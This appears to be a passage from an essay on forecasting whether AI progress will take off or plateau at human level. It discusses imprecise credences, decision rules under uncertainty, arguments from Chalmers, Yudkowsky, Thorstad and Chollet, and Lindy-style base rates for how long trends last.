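The width of a range is also a poor measure of how much evidence supports it. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, their testimony adds evidence, but a person who hears it may still need a wide range. Similarly, someone might read fifty papers on the returns to research, find that they conflict, and end up with as wide a range for takeoff as someone who had read nothing.

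### Telling a tie from the lack of a view

One can test whether a person who says "fifty-fifty" means it by offering them a choice between £100 if AI takes off and £100 if it plateaus, assuming one of the two will happen. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 in each is indifferent. If the takeoff prize rises to £101, that bet is worth £50.50 to them and the other is still worth £50, so they should take the takeoff bet without hesitation.

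Someone whose credence runs from 0.2 to 0.8 has no such reason to switch. The committee member at 0.2 values the improved takeoff bet at £20.20 and the plateau bet at £80, while the member at 0.8 values them at £80.80 and £20. The extra pound doesn't change which bet either member prefers. The takeoff prize would have to rise above £400 before every member preferred the takeoff bet, since 0.2 × £400 equals 0.8 × £100.

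Philosophers call this sweetening. A small improvement to one option breaks a tie, but it leaves a person undecided if they had no view to begin with. Some people defend equal weight only on the grounds that nobody knows. If an extra pound wouldn't settle the choice for them, 0.5 is the wrong description of what they believe.

The test cannot show how much evidence a credence is based on. Someone who reaches 0.5 by weighing every published estimate of r should switch for a pound, and so should someone who reaches 0.5 by applying the principle of indifference to two labels.

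### Updating a range

When evidence arrives, each member of the committee updates by Bayes' rule, and the updated credences form the new range. Suppose again that takeoff and plateau are the only possible outcomes, and that the evidence is three times as probable given takeoff as given a plateau. A member whose credence in takeoff is 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a credence of 0.43. A member at 0.8 starts with odds of 4 to 1 and ends with odds of 12 to 1, which is a credence of 0.92. The table shows the effect of further, independent evidence of the same strength.

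| Starting credence in takeoff | After one piece of evidence | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.20 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000009 | 0.0002 |

The first piece of evidence narrows the range from 0.2–0.8 to 0.43–0.92, and the second narrows it to 0.69–0.97. Equal weight, or 0.5, is still in the range after the first piece but not after the second. A person who starts with this range can rule out equal weight only after seeing evidence with a combined likelihood ratio above 4, in either direction.

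All of this assumes that the members agree on the likelihood ratio. They may not, because takeoff and plateau are broad hypotheses and people can disagree about what to expect under each. If some members think the ratio is 3 and others think the evidence is irrelevant, the range widens from 0.2–0.8 to 0.2–0.92.

### Belief inertia

The last two rows of the table show the problem with a very wide range. Suppose a committee has members at every credence between 0 and 1. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the member who started at 0.25 is at 0.5, and the member who started at about 0.003 is at 0.01. Every credence between 0 and 1 still has a member at it after the update, so the range still runs from 0 to 1, and stronger evidence wouldn't change that. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A person who expresses total ignorance about takeoff in this way can never learn anything about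 it.

The problem is awkward because the argument for ranges seems to lead directly to it. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes a version of the view on which a person's set must include every credence function compatible with their evidence. If they have very little evidence, the set must include almost every credence function. Chandler's argument about r and 1/r has a similar result, since the set that satisfies both of his requirements is the set of all probability functions.

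Leaving out the most extreme members avoids this problem. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma for people who think beliefs should reflect only the evidence. They cannot learn if they keep the extreme members, but if they drop them, they seem to be relying on an opinion that no evidence supports.

In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) replies that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences, and offers an imprecise solution to van Fraassen's factory puzzle. Walley's work on repeated events shows how a range can start at its widest and still narrow. Each committee member begins as if they had already seen two tosses of a coin, split between heads and tails in whatever proportion they choose. After *j* heads in *n* real tosses, the range for the probability of heads on the next toss runs from *j*/(*n*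 + 2) to (*j* + 2)/(*n* + 2). The range is 0 to 1 before any tosses, and 0.75 to 0.92 after nine heads in ten. Laplace's rule gives the probability held by the member who starts with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail.

This works because no member of the set counts for more than two tosses' worth of evidence. The method is harder to apply to AI because a takeoff from human level can happen only once, so there are no repeated trials to count until someone decides which past events were similar enough. If a person's range for the probability of takeoff itself covers everything between 0 and 1, and their evidence comes as likelihood ratios, the range will still cover everything between 0 and 1 after they update.

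### Where the edges come from

To be useful, a range needs a lower bound above 0 and an upper bound below 1, and critics object that choosing two bounds is at least as arbitrary as choosing one number. If the evidence gives no reason to choose 0.5 over 0.51, it also gives no reason to choose a lower bound of 0.2 over 0.19.

The range from 0.2 to 0.8 is a good target for this objection. It came from assuming that r lies between 1/4 and 4. If r could be anywhere between 1/8 and 8, an even spread over r would give an 89 per cent chance that r exceeds 1, and an even spread over 1/r would give 11 per cent, so the range would be 0.11 to 0.89. With r between 1/2 and 4, it would be 0.43 to 0.86. Even the fact that the range centres on 0.5 is a product of the assumed limits. (Using it for takeoff involves a further leap, because r could exceed 1 without producing one.)

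Some defenders accept that the endpoints of the range are vague. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon suggests that they should be, just as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. Vague endpoints make the view harder to write down neatly, but nobody has to treat 0.2 as a special cutoff.

A more practical answer to the charge of arbitrariness is that the exact edge of a range often doesn't matter. A decision may be the same whether the edge is 0.2, 0.19 or 0.11. If it isn't, the person learns that the decision depends on something they can't justify. Someone with a single credence of 0.5 won't learn this unless they try other numbers, and then they are in effect using a range. The charge therefore seems correct, but it applies at least as strongly to precise credences.

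### Dilation

Roger White defended the principle of indifference by blaming its paradoxes on false judgements of symmetry. In the same paper, he devised a different objection to ranges. In a version about AI takeoff, a friend who knows whether AI will take off or plateau paints over a fair coin so that nobody can tell heads from tails. The friend then writes the true outcome, "takeoff" or "plateau", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, explains all this, and tosses the coin.

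Before the toss, an onlooker whose credence in takeoff runs from 0.2 to 0.8 has a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads. Suppose the coin lands with "takeoff" showing. It has landed heads if and only if AI will take off, so the onlooker must now have the same credence in heads as in takeoff. Seeing a word on a fair coin is no evidence about AI, so the credence in takeoff doesn't change. The credence in heads therefore spreads from 0.5 to the range 0.2 to 0.8. It would have spread to the same range if "plateau" had been showing.

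This spreading is called dilation. It seems odd that evidence should leave a person with a vaguer opinion about a coin they know to be fair, and odder that they can predict before the toss that this will happen whichever word comes up.

Joyce's answer, in a 2010 defence of imprecise credences, depends on the individual credences within the range. Take the committee member who gives takeoff 0.3. If "takeoff" is showing, that member's credence in heads falls to 0.3, and if "plateau" is showing, it rises to 0.7. Both changes are sensible for someone who expects a plateau. The two words are equally likely to come up, so the member's average credence after the toss is still 0.5, as is every other member's. The range has the same edges after either word, but the members have changed places within it, so the two states of belief differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns more generally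 that the edges of a range leave out part of what a person believes.

Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that this doesn't solve the puzzle. Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle is roughly that people should already have the credences they expect to have later, provided they will change their minds only by learning. Topey argues that combining Joyce's account with this principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so a defender of ranges must either find a good reason to reject Reflection or accept precise credences in White's case.

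How damaging the puzzle is depends largely on whether Reflection should apply to a whole range or to each probability in it. In the coin case, each probability satisfies Reflection, so the puzzle seems less damaging than it did at first. Even so, anyone who adopts a range for takeoff must accept that some evidence will make their opinions on other matters less definite.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

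Whether to use a range depends partly on the kind of ignorance involved. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two ways in which people can be unable to tell which of two actions would have better consequences.

Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other pedestrians, which could affect who meets whom and which children they have, and so lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But each such story has an exact, equally plausible counterpart in which walking past produces the dictator. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks equal credence is clearly right in this case, even though nobody knows how to state the principle of indifference so that it covers the case and avoids the paradoxes. The far-off effects then cancel out in expectation, so helping is better because it benefits the old lady.

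Giving bednets to prevent malaria is different. It saves children's lives, which changes the future size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and no agreed way to weigh them. This is complex cluelessness, in which a person has some reasons to expect one action to turn out much better, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to compare them.

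Some questions about AI are simple because their possible answers are symmetric. One example is whether the first human-level system will finish training in an even-numbered or an odd-numbered minute. Every scenario for one has a matching scenario for the other, so the obvious answer is a probability of 0.5 each.

The main reason to expect takeoff is that companies could run millions of AI researchers who would improve their own successors. The reasons to expect a plateau include ideas becoming harder to find and experiments running short of computing power. These arguments are not symmetric. They concern different parts of the research process, rest on different evidence, and could differ greatly in strength.

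This is complex cluelessness. In such cases, Greaves writes, "there is no remotely plausible epistemic principle mandating equal credences" merely because the arguments on each side are inconclusive. The situation is symmetric only if it is described as some reasons for and some against, without regard to what the reasons are. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited (2019)* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves allows. If so, indifference is harder to justify even in the case of the old lady, which does not help an advocate of equal weight.

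Still, not everyone has to adopt a range. Greaves explores imprecise credences as one account of complex cluelessness, but allows that the orthodox view may be correct, in which case each person settles on a precise credence however they can. Decisions about which job to take, whether to have children or whether to go to war also involve good reasons on both sides and no standard way to weigh them, and most people make them by rough judgement. A forecaster who studies the arguments about AI and says 0.35 is doing something similar. Someone who says 0.5 after the same study may be as reasonable, but neither can justify their number just by pointing out that the arguments are inconclusive.

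### Acting on a range

Suppose that a takeoff would cause a loss of 20, in whatever units, and that a precaution taken now would avert all of it but involve a certain loss of 1. The precaution is worth taking for anyone whose credence in takeoff is above 1/20. The expected saving is 4 at a credence of 0.2 and 16 at 0.8, so nobody needs to settle on a single number within that range before acting.

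If the precaution costs 10, whether it is worth taking depends on which probability in the range is used. At 0.2, it costs 6 more than it is expected to save, and at 0.8, it is expected to save 6 more than it costs. People who hold a range then need a further rule to decide. The table applies five such rules. Elga discusses the midpoint rule, Greaves compares the liberal, restrictive and supervaluational rules, and the maximin rule comes from work by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin (1982) and by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989).

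| Rule | How it works | Precaution costing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Act on the middle of the range, here 0.5 | An exact tie |
| Liberal | Rule out an option only if another is better according to every member | Either choice is permissible |
| Restrictive | Permit an option only if no member thinks another is better | Neither choice is permissible |
| Supervaluational | Treat a verdict as settled only if every member shares it | No settled answer |
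| Maximin | Choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Take the precaution |

Maximin favours the precaution because it costs 10 for certain, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 16 under the most pessimistic probability in the range. A person who follows this rule would pay anything up to 16. The rule is milder than the maximin rule in Pettigrew's argument for indifference, because it considers the worst expected result within the range rather than the worst possible outcome, but the most pessimistic probability still determines the choice.

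The liberal rule leaves people free to choose but doesn't explain why the choice feels hard. Greaves compares the choice to that of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay. A sensible ass would have picked one at random without regret. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 in takeoff is in the ass's position, since the precaution costs 10 and is expected to save 10. A penny's discount would settle the matter for them, but not for someone with a range of credences. The restrictive rule treats the case as a dilemma in which every option is wrong, which seems harsh when the decision is only whether to buy insurance. Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising account of the discomfort people feel, though it doesn't help them decide.

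With a range from 0 to 1, the committee disagrees even about the precaution costing 1, because some members have credences below 1/20. So a range wide enough to express complete ignorance settles neither the easy decision nor the hard one.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that none of these rules can be right, and that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. The argument uses two bets, restated here as bets on takeoff offered to someone whose credence in it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

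| | AI takes off | AI plateaus | Expected value at 0.2 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | +$10 | −$5 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$5 | +$10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 | +$5 | +$5 |

A person is offered Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B. They know in advance that both are coming, care only about money, and learn nothing about AI in between. Accepting both guarantees $5, so it can't be rational to reject both. Anyone with a precise credence will accept at least one, because Bet A looks good to anyone below 0.6 and Bet B to anyone above 0.4. But the liberal rule makes each bet optional for a person with the range, so they may turn down A and then B, and miss the guaranteed $5. Maximin does worse, since a person who applies it to each bet separately has to reject both.

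Elga considers several repairs. One, the midpoint rule, gives the right answer but tells people to bet exactly as if their credence were 0.5. If the evidence is too thin to justify a precise credence, it is hard to see how it could justify precise betting odds. Another proposal is that rejecting Bet A narrows the person's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so they will accept Bet B. Elga replies that rejecting a bet is no evidence about the outcome being bet on, just as choosing to wear a raincoat is no evidence of rain.

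A person might instead plan to accept B if they reject A. Elga compares this person with someone who was only ever offered B. When B is offered, both have the same beliefs, face the same possible gains and losses, and care only about money. Elga concludes that if one can rationally refuse B, so can the other. He makes the same objection to a rule that forbids refusing both bets but permits each refusal by itself.

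The philosopher Isaac Levi, who proposed a permissive rule of this kind, accepted that a rational person might reject both bets. Some decision theorists hold that people have reason to stick to a good plan even when dropping it would be permissible if they considered a later choice on its own. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also reply directly to Elga, arguing that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

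People who make their choices one at a time do face this danger. Suppose that exactly one of takeoff and plateau will happen, that either would cause a loss of 20, and that a separate precaution against each costs 15. Someone who applied maximin to each precaution in isolation would buy both, spending 30 to avoid a loss of 20. Comparing whole packages before buying anything reveals the mistake, because buying neither is cheaper than buying both under every probability in the range. Governments and companies can usually make that comparison. It is less clear whether a perfectly rational person with a range has a reason to follow the plan afterwards, and Elga's challenge still has some force there.

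Even if Elga is right, his argument gives very little support to equal weight. He requires each person to have a precise credence, but allows that the same evidence may permit different people to have different ones. Someone with a credence of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 in takeoff would accept at least one of the two bets, so a person who gives up ranges because of this argument still needs a reason to choose 0.5.

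## Arguments that one hypothesis bears the burden of proof

Some writers argue that one side of the takeoff debate bears the burden of proof, and that the other side's view should stand until that burden is met. In terms of credence, this means that one hypothesis starts out less probable than the other. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) similarly defines an "extraordinary" claim as one with a low prior probability that only strong evidence can raise. If such an argument succeeds, it shows that premise 2 of the symmetry argument is false without anyone having to measure the returns to research.

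### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's argument into numbered steps in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
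3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other systems, such as a war or a decision not to build them. Chalmers thinks such decisions are the most likely obstacle, so someone could accept the whole argument and still give a plateau a substantial probability.

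The takeoff and plateau hypotheses both assume premise 1. Premise 2 relies on the fact that people can usually improve a new program soon after they write it. Premise 3 repeats that step many times. Suppose a system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. According to what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, it will also be at least 10 per cent better at designing systems, so it can produce a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. About 48 such steps multiply intelligence by 100. But if a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence rises by only about 21 per cent in total, however many steps follow. Repeated improvement can therefore produce an explosion or a plateau, depending on whether the proportionality thesis is true.

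Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that gains stay proportional through a long series of improvements. Thorstad adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

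Both objections seem right, and Chalmers never claimed to have settled the matter. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to 26 commentaries, he calls the proportionality thesis "the key issue" and regrets that none of the commentators focused on it. He also describes a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in a Berkeley audience. In the parody, a superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including teaching teachers, and so could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't generally produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. Good's reasoning therefore favours takeoff only if AI research differs from teaching in some relevant way. One difference is that a developer can copy an improved AI researcher thousands of times.

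The premises also don't specify how fast the steps happen. At one step a year, 48 steps would take nearly half a century, which could be ordinary steady growth. To get a takeoff, Chalmers has to add that the later systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain and so finish each step sooner.

### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, draws on the fossil record. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky infers that steady selection pressure kept producing substantial gains in intelligence. Natural selection did not become better at increasing intelligence along the way, whereas an AI that works on its own design does. If a process of constant power could make steady progress, a process that gains power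 as it progresses should accelerate.

The fossil record is better evidence than one comparison between Turing and an average person, but it has several weaknesses, most of which Yudkowsky acknowledges. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, so gains could have stayed steady even as returns fell. Some things that evolved easily may be hard to engineer. There is also a selection effect, because nobody exists to study the fossils on planets where intelligence failed to evolve. Thorstad's complaint about local evidence applies too, because the fossil record covers only the climb to human level, and the takeoff and plateau hypotheses differ about what happens after that.

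Yudkowsky also compares AI progress to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. They doubled that slowly because a small share of them emerged after a delay. If the reaction had not depended on those late neutrons, the same ratio would have doubled the total every tenth of a second. Similarly, returns just above the threshold for acceleration could lead to a fast takeoff or a very slow one, depending on how long an AI system takes to help build a better one.

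### Would stopping at human level be a coincidence?

A common objection to a plateau is that human level would be an odd place for AI to stop. Chalmers would be surprised if evolution had only recently reached, or nearly reached, the upper limit of intelligence. Yudkowsky knows of no reason why improving a mind should suddenly become much harder just above human level, and he notes that the human mind is poorly suited to some modern tasks, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers, which most people can't do in their heads. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares assuming a limit at human level to learning that the fastest person runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

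This argument itself uses a form of the principle of indifference. It spreads credence over the range of levels at which progress might stop, and human level covers very little of that range. The choice of scale matters less here than it did for r, because the narrow band around human level gets a small share of the credence on any scale that doesn't cluster the possible stopping points there.

How much the coincidence argument counts against a plateau depends on how "plateau" is defined. Under the five-year definitions used earlier, a plateau means less than half a year's worth of progress in the five years after AI reaches human level. AI would have to stall within a narrow range for that to happen, so the argument is a serious problem for this kind of plateau. But if AI kept improving at its old pace for three years after reaching human level and then stalled for thirty, the first five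 years would count as steady growth, even though most people looking back would call the whole period a plateau. The coincidence argument gives no reason to doubt this future, because the level at which AI stalls has nothing to do with human ability.

Human level might also be special because humans build AI. Researchers may find it harder to improve systems that approach their own ability, and if so, Martian researchers would get stuck near the Martian level. Chalmers mentions such a limit but doesn't find it very plausible. In answer to a related objection, he notes that machine learning may produce an intelligent system without anyone first having a complete theory of intelligence. And once AI reaches human level, it can do research too, so a limit on what a few thousand people can design may not hold for millions of AI researchers.

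Training data could also hold AI near human level. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that when there is no good information about the desired outcome, AI mostly has to learn from what people do, and so will not do better than people at such tasks. One counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky cites in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and after three days it was far better than any person. But every game of Go has a clear winner, and Acemoglu is talking about tasks without such a clear measure of success. AI research includes both kinds of task. A developer can measure whether a new training method makes a model cheaper to run, but it is much harder to score the choice of which problem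 to study next.

Some people argue that AI will pass quickly through the range of human ability, because the brains of the least and most able people are nearly identical and so the step between them must be small. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies with the analogy of a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because they have broken parts. An afternoon of repairs might make a broken rocket car fast, but someone who has just built their first two-mile-per-hour car may be two centuries away from building a rocket car. Differences in ability between people may likewise come largely from harmful mutations in a shared design, and if so, they are very weak evidence about how hard it is to improve that design.

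So the coincidence argument makes a plateau less likely but raises the probability of takeoff only slightly. Suppose someone starts with 0.2 on each of the five outcomes defined earlier, and the argument cuts the weight of a plateau to a quarter. After rescaling, a plateau has a probability of about 6 per cent and each of the other outcomes, including takeoff, has about 24 per cent. Takeoff and a plateau no longer have equal weight, because takeoff is now four times as probable, but its probability has risen by only about 4 percentage points.

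### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which is a stronger claim than rapid takeoff because it holds that AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. A takeoff that compressed ten years of progress into one and then leveled off would fall well short of that, so some of Thorstad's objections are weaker when applied to takeoff.

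One objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.

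That seems right, but chips kept improving throughout the period because the industry devoted far more labour and capital to them. Automating AI research would also greatly increase the supply of labour. Whether this would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas depends on r, and the history of drugs and chips doesn't settle the value of r for AI software. Thorstad also accepts that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Ten years' worth of progress might fall within that range.

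The objection is stronger against an argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom supposed that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant. Each improvement would then make the next one easier, and in Bostrom's model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity after 18 months. Thorstad points out that the effort to improve chips grew enormously, and that doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double a machine's intelligence.

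Thorstad next raises the problem of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, which is the threshold for takeoff used earlier. If a fifth of AI research couldn't be sped up, the limit would be a fivefold speed-up, and there would be no takeoff. But that wouldn't support a plateau, because the work AI can't speed up would still get done at the old pace. Unless something else changes, progress should be at least as fast as before.

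Physical limits could support a plateau more directly. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat at high power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. If chips stopped improving, AI would lose a source of progress that doesn't depend on AI improving itself, but developers could still buy more chips and write better software. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to support many generations of AI+. Hardly anyone denies that physical limits exist, but people disagree about how far above human level they lie.

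Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require its inputs to grow faster than exponentially.

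If performance has been rising in a straight line, takeoff only requires it to rise ten times faster for a year. Computing power would have to double ten times as often as before, or software would have to improve enough to have the same effect. That is a lot to ask, but it isn't absurd in the way infinite growth is.

### Chollet and the chimpanzee test

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued more broadly in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. He pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving tools, yet according to Chollet its progress has been roughly linear, because bottlenecks appear wherever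 one part of a system gets ahead of the rest.

Yudkowsky, replying for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks why each argument doesn't also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, and the cleverest chimpanzee is not much more powerful than the others, but people have walked on the Moon. This is a good answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but a much weaker argument for a fast one, since human brains took millions of years to evolve and people then needed many thousands of years to build a rocket.

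Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to wait for their computers, and guesses that progress might then be 50 times faster. He has no data for that number, but even a tenfold speed-up would be enough for a takeoff. He also rejects Chollet's claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially, citing the growth of the world economy. This example refutes the claim as Chollet stated it, but an economy that grows by a similar percentage each year is growing steadily, so it adds little support for a takeoff.

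Chollet expected civilisation to use each generation of AI to keep expanding what the next one could do, so he wasn't predicting a plateau. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar position in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject a fast takeoff but say they are not claiming progress will stop. Such sceptics give reasons to move credence from takeoff to steady growth or a limited speed-up, and an advocate of equal weight can't count those reasons as support for a plateau.

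### Counting assumptions

Thorstad's first reason for doubting the singularity hypothesis is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By his definition, this means that the hypothesis starts with a low probability, which needs a justification. If the justification is bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, then listing it as a separate reason counts the same evidence twice. The justification could instead be the historical rarity of long periods of accelerating growth. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which one 1960 model projected would reach infinity by 2026, and which the United Nations later expected to level off at around 11 billion. But if unusual growth makes a hypothesis extraordinary, a sudden and lasting halt to a fast-moving technology also needs a good deal of evidence.

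Fisher and Severini also place a high burden of proof on people who expect AI to transform society, who they say must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that history follows stable long-run patterns, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. The first requirement favours neither hypothesis here, because takeoff and plateau both assume that human-level AI exists. They find unproven assumptions among the sceptics as well. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who expects technologies to follow S-shaped curves that flatten out, fitted one to internet use in 2005 and predicted that it would level off at about 72 per cent. The figure in the United States is now about 92 per cent.

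Another common argument against takeoff is that it requires several conditions to hold at once, but this is also true of a plateau.

| | Takeoff requires | Plateau requires |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI researchers find improvements much faster than people did | Millions of AI researchers find almost no improvements |
| Computing power | Experiments don't hold research back too much | Extra chips stop helping, or developers stop getting them |
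| Data | AI can learn enough from sources other than human examples | No new source of data helps much |
| Human choices | Nobody halts or greatly slows the research | No company or country finds a way round the obstacle |
| Duration | The faster pace brings ten years' worth of progress within a year | The halt lasts for at least five years |

If each of the five requirements for takeoff has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 33 per cent. The same calculation gives 33 per cent for a plateau. These figures are only illustrative, and the method is a poor one because someone could split every requirement in two, give each half 80 per cent, and lower the answer to 11 per cent without learning anything. The principle of indifference has the same problem, since its answer depends on how the outcomes are divided.

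The requirements are also not independent. An international ban on large training runs could meet most of the requirements for a plateau at once, while a single discovery that made AI much better at learning from experience could meet several of those for takeoff. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent will usually give an answer that is too low, and there is no reason to expect the error to be the same size for takeoff and plateau.

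The list does show why the outcomes in the middle deserve a good share of credence. One severe bottleneck could prevent a takeoff, but AI could still avoid a plateau if even one route to improving it remained. Yudkowsky argues that the alternatives to an intelligence explosion sound simpler only because nobody has defended them in as much detail. That is a fair reply to someone who has a particular alternative in mind, such as a plateau, but a weaker reply to people who doubt takeoff as a group, because they don't have to agree on what will happen instead.

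### Setting speculative risks aside

One could also decline to assign probabilities to speculative outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and further research might settle the question. They count catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, as speculative, but not nuclear war. They argue that probability estimates for AI risks have no sound basis, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from.

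The AI Futures Project reads this as advice to policymakers not to focus on such risks, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't put it that way. The group accepts that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but its first objection is that the difference is only one of degree. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 are below 16 per cent and a quarter are above 40 per cent. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could settle that question too.

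The group also objects that ignoring speculative risks can be disastrous. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. A single case can't show how often such warnings come true, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. But the group's main point doesn't depend on the example. Someone who is very uncertain whether a danger is real has no grounds for acting as if it certainly isn't.

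Takeoff and plateau are both speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because nobody knows whether either is possible under the conditions that will hold when AI reaches human level, and better measurements of AI research could help settle the matter. Someone who set aside all speculative hypotheses would have to plan as though neither could happen. That would also give them equal weight, but the weight would be zero, which would need as much justification as 0.5.

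## What past trends and technologies suggest

Someone who finds these general arguments unpersuasive can instead look at what usually happened to similar trends and technologies in the past. Psychologists call this taking the outside view. Most of the difficulty is in choosing a reference class, the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate.

### How long trends last

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) replies to people who dismiss forecasts of powerful AI because every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, a curve that starts out exponential and then flattens. Alexander agrees that AI progress must flatten eventually, but he doesn't think this is a reason to expect it to flatten soon. He argues that if nobody understands what drives a trend, we should by default expect it to last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's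 Law. He dates the start of rapid AI progress to 2019, seven years before the essay, and gives the trend a 22 per cent chance of ending within another two years.

The number comes from treating the present as a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend, now seven years old, ends within two years, more than seven-ninths of its life is already over. A random moment has a 2/9 chance, or 22 per cent, of falling that late. By the same reasoning, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *b*/(*a* + *b*) of ending in the next *b* years. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published this rule in 1993. According to *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), he had first used it on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when he predicted that the wall would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

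The answer depends heavily on when the clock starts.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth meeting that founded the field | 70 years | 2/72 = 3% | 5/75 = 7% |
| 2012, the rise of deep learning | 14 years | 2/16 = 12.5% | 5/19 = 26% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 2/9 = 22% | 5/12 = 42% |
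| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 2/4 = 50% | 5/7 = 71% |

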